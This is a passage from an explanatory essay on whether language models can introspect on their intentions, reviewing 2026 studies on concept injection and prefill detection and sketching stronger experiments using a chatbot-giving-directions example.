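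Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that these tests show introspection in a strong sense. They added trials in which the prompt pushed a model towards a concept, with no injection. Four open-weight models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when the researchers had told them to distinguish prompting from injection. The models seemed to detect that something was odd, not that someone had altered their activations. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' model did about as well when they falsely told it that they had changed its weights (the settings a network learns in training), which supports the same interpretation.

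Singh and colleagues also argue that a report can depend on an internal state without the model representing that state as its own. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number got too high would be sensitive to its internal state without representing anything about itself. They say researchers would need to find a separate process that represents the model's ordinary states to show that the model is doing more than such a program.

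Zou and colleagues answer that noticing an anomaly *is* a kind of introspection, provided that it meets Lindsey's criteria. They may be right about the word, but noticing anomalies wouldn't help a model much with recognizing its intentions, because having a plan is normal. A model could detect that something unusual had happened inside it without being able to tell what it had planned to say.

### Newer models and other tests

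In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested several newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5, with more natural prefills than "bread". They asked for preferences, such as between indie games and blockbusters, and kept the questions that the model answered consistently. They then inserted text in the model's reply that favoured the other option and asked whether someone had prefilled any of its words. Depending on where they put the text, Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions, and it never raised a false alarm. With stronger prompting, it detected 95% of insertions in its reasoning.

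This doesn't show that Opus 4.5 introspects better than the models Lindsey tested. Wang and colleagues found that models were more likely to identify a prefill if its style didn't match their own, and anyone who knew how Claude writes could also notice such a mismatch. Some long transcripts contained hidden tags accidentally left by software, which Opus 4.5 mentioned as a clue. Opus 4.5 was good at recognising prefills in coding transcripts but near chance on chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. Opus 4.6 disowned almost everything in the coding transcripts, including most of its own successful work. A test like this would need injections, or something similar, to distinguish a memory of having planned the text from a judgment about its style.

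Models can also react to a prefill without saying so. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses a technique that lists the words a model's activations dispose it to say, now or later. When researchers prefilled a model's reply with something that went against its preferences, "BUT" appeared among these words. The model might have registered the text as not its own, or it might have made an ordinary prediction, since "but" often follows a statement that Claude would disagree with.

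A state can affect a model's behaviour without showing up in its reports. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes injecting a pain state that changed a model's behaviour. The researchers could detect the state in the activations at the point where the model formed its answer, and could train the model to name the state without error. But without that training, none of their methods got the model to report pain more often than in matched controls, apart from one difference of 2.2 percentage points. An intention could likewise affect a model's output without showing up in its reports.

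### What "intended" means in the prefill experiment

Claude was wrong to accept "bread" as its own word, because Lindsey had put it in the reply and the injected concept played no part in putting it there. Claude's answer meets the criterion of grounding, because it depended on the earlier activations, but not the criterion of accuracy. The experiment fooled Claude and so showed what it uses as evidence that it meant something. People were fooled in a similar way when they heard a recording of their own voice and accepted words they hadn't said.

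Lindsey suggests that Claude compares the word in its reply with the reply it had predicted. He sometimes calls these predictions "intentions" because Claude's words normally come from them. The term has some basis, since Claude's representation of "rabbit" guided the line it then wrote.

But an output can match a model's prediction without the model having intended it. When a friend says "salt and", most people expect "pepper", but they don't intend the friend's next word. The "bread" experiment doesn't distinguish between expecting a word and intending to say it, since an injection could produce either. The injected concept also didn't guide what Lindsey typed, so it wasn't an intention in action.

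Even a real plan to say "bread" would not amount to a communicative intention, for much the same reason as the plan for a rhyme. Lindsey had asked Claude what word came to mind, so its reply at least answered a question. But the test didn't vary what Lindsey knew, what he would learn from the word, or whether he would recognise that Claude was trying to tell him something.

If the woman giving directions did mean "left", she made the opposite mistake to Claude's. She would deny having shown the man the way when her hand had shown it, whereas Claude accepted a word it hadn't produced. In both cases, asking the speaker doesn't settle whether they meant the signal, so we have to know what led to it.

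### What a stronger test would need

A better experiment would start with a plan that the chatbot had formed itself and that affected its reply. The street sign experiment could provide one by finding an internal state that determines whether the chatbot says "left". Researchers would then run conversations without changing anything and ask the chatbot what it had been trying to do. Its answers would have to be correct in these conversations, as well as change when researchers interfered in others.

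They would also need cases in which the same words served another purpose, such as the man asking the chatbot to read "Turn left at the bakery" aloud from an old guidebook so he can check his pronunciation. To rule out answers based on rereading the conversation, the researchers could leave the text alone and swap only the stored activations that represent the chatbot's purpose. They could compare the chatbot's answers with those of a second model given only the text, as Nisbett and Wilson required for people. If the chatbot's answer changed with the swapped activations and the second model's didn't, the chatbot's report would depend on more than the text.

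To separate intention from expectation, the researchers could prefill the chatbot's reply with a word it had expected the *man* to say. If the chatbot claimed to have meant that word, it would be confusing expectation with intention. The researchers should also include prompts that make a reply unusual without any injection, as Singh and colleagues did.

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) notes that yes-or-no questions about tampering are unreliable because models tend to say "yes", so it instead alters a model's answer and observes how the model reacts without being asked. The researchers could do this with the directions by changing "left" to "right" and seeing whether the chatbot corrects itself. A correction would suggest that the chatbot was keeping track of what the man needed to know, though it could also come from working out the route again.

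Metacognitive representation would be the hardest part to show. The researchers would have to find a representation in the chatbot of its purpose of telling the man the way, separate from the activations that carry out that purpose. Suppose they disabled this representation and the chatbot still said "left" whenever he needed to know, but could no longer say that it had meant to tell him. That would be good evidence that its reports had come from representing its own intention.
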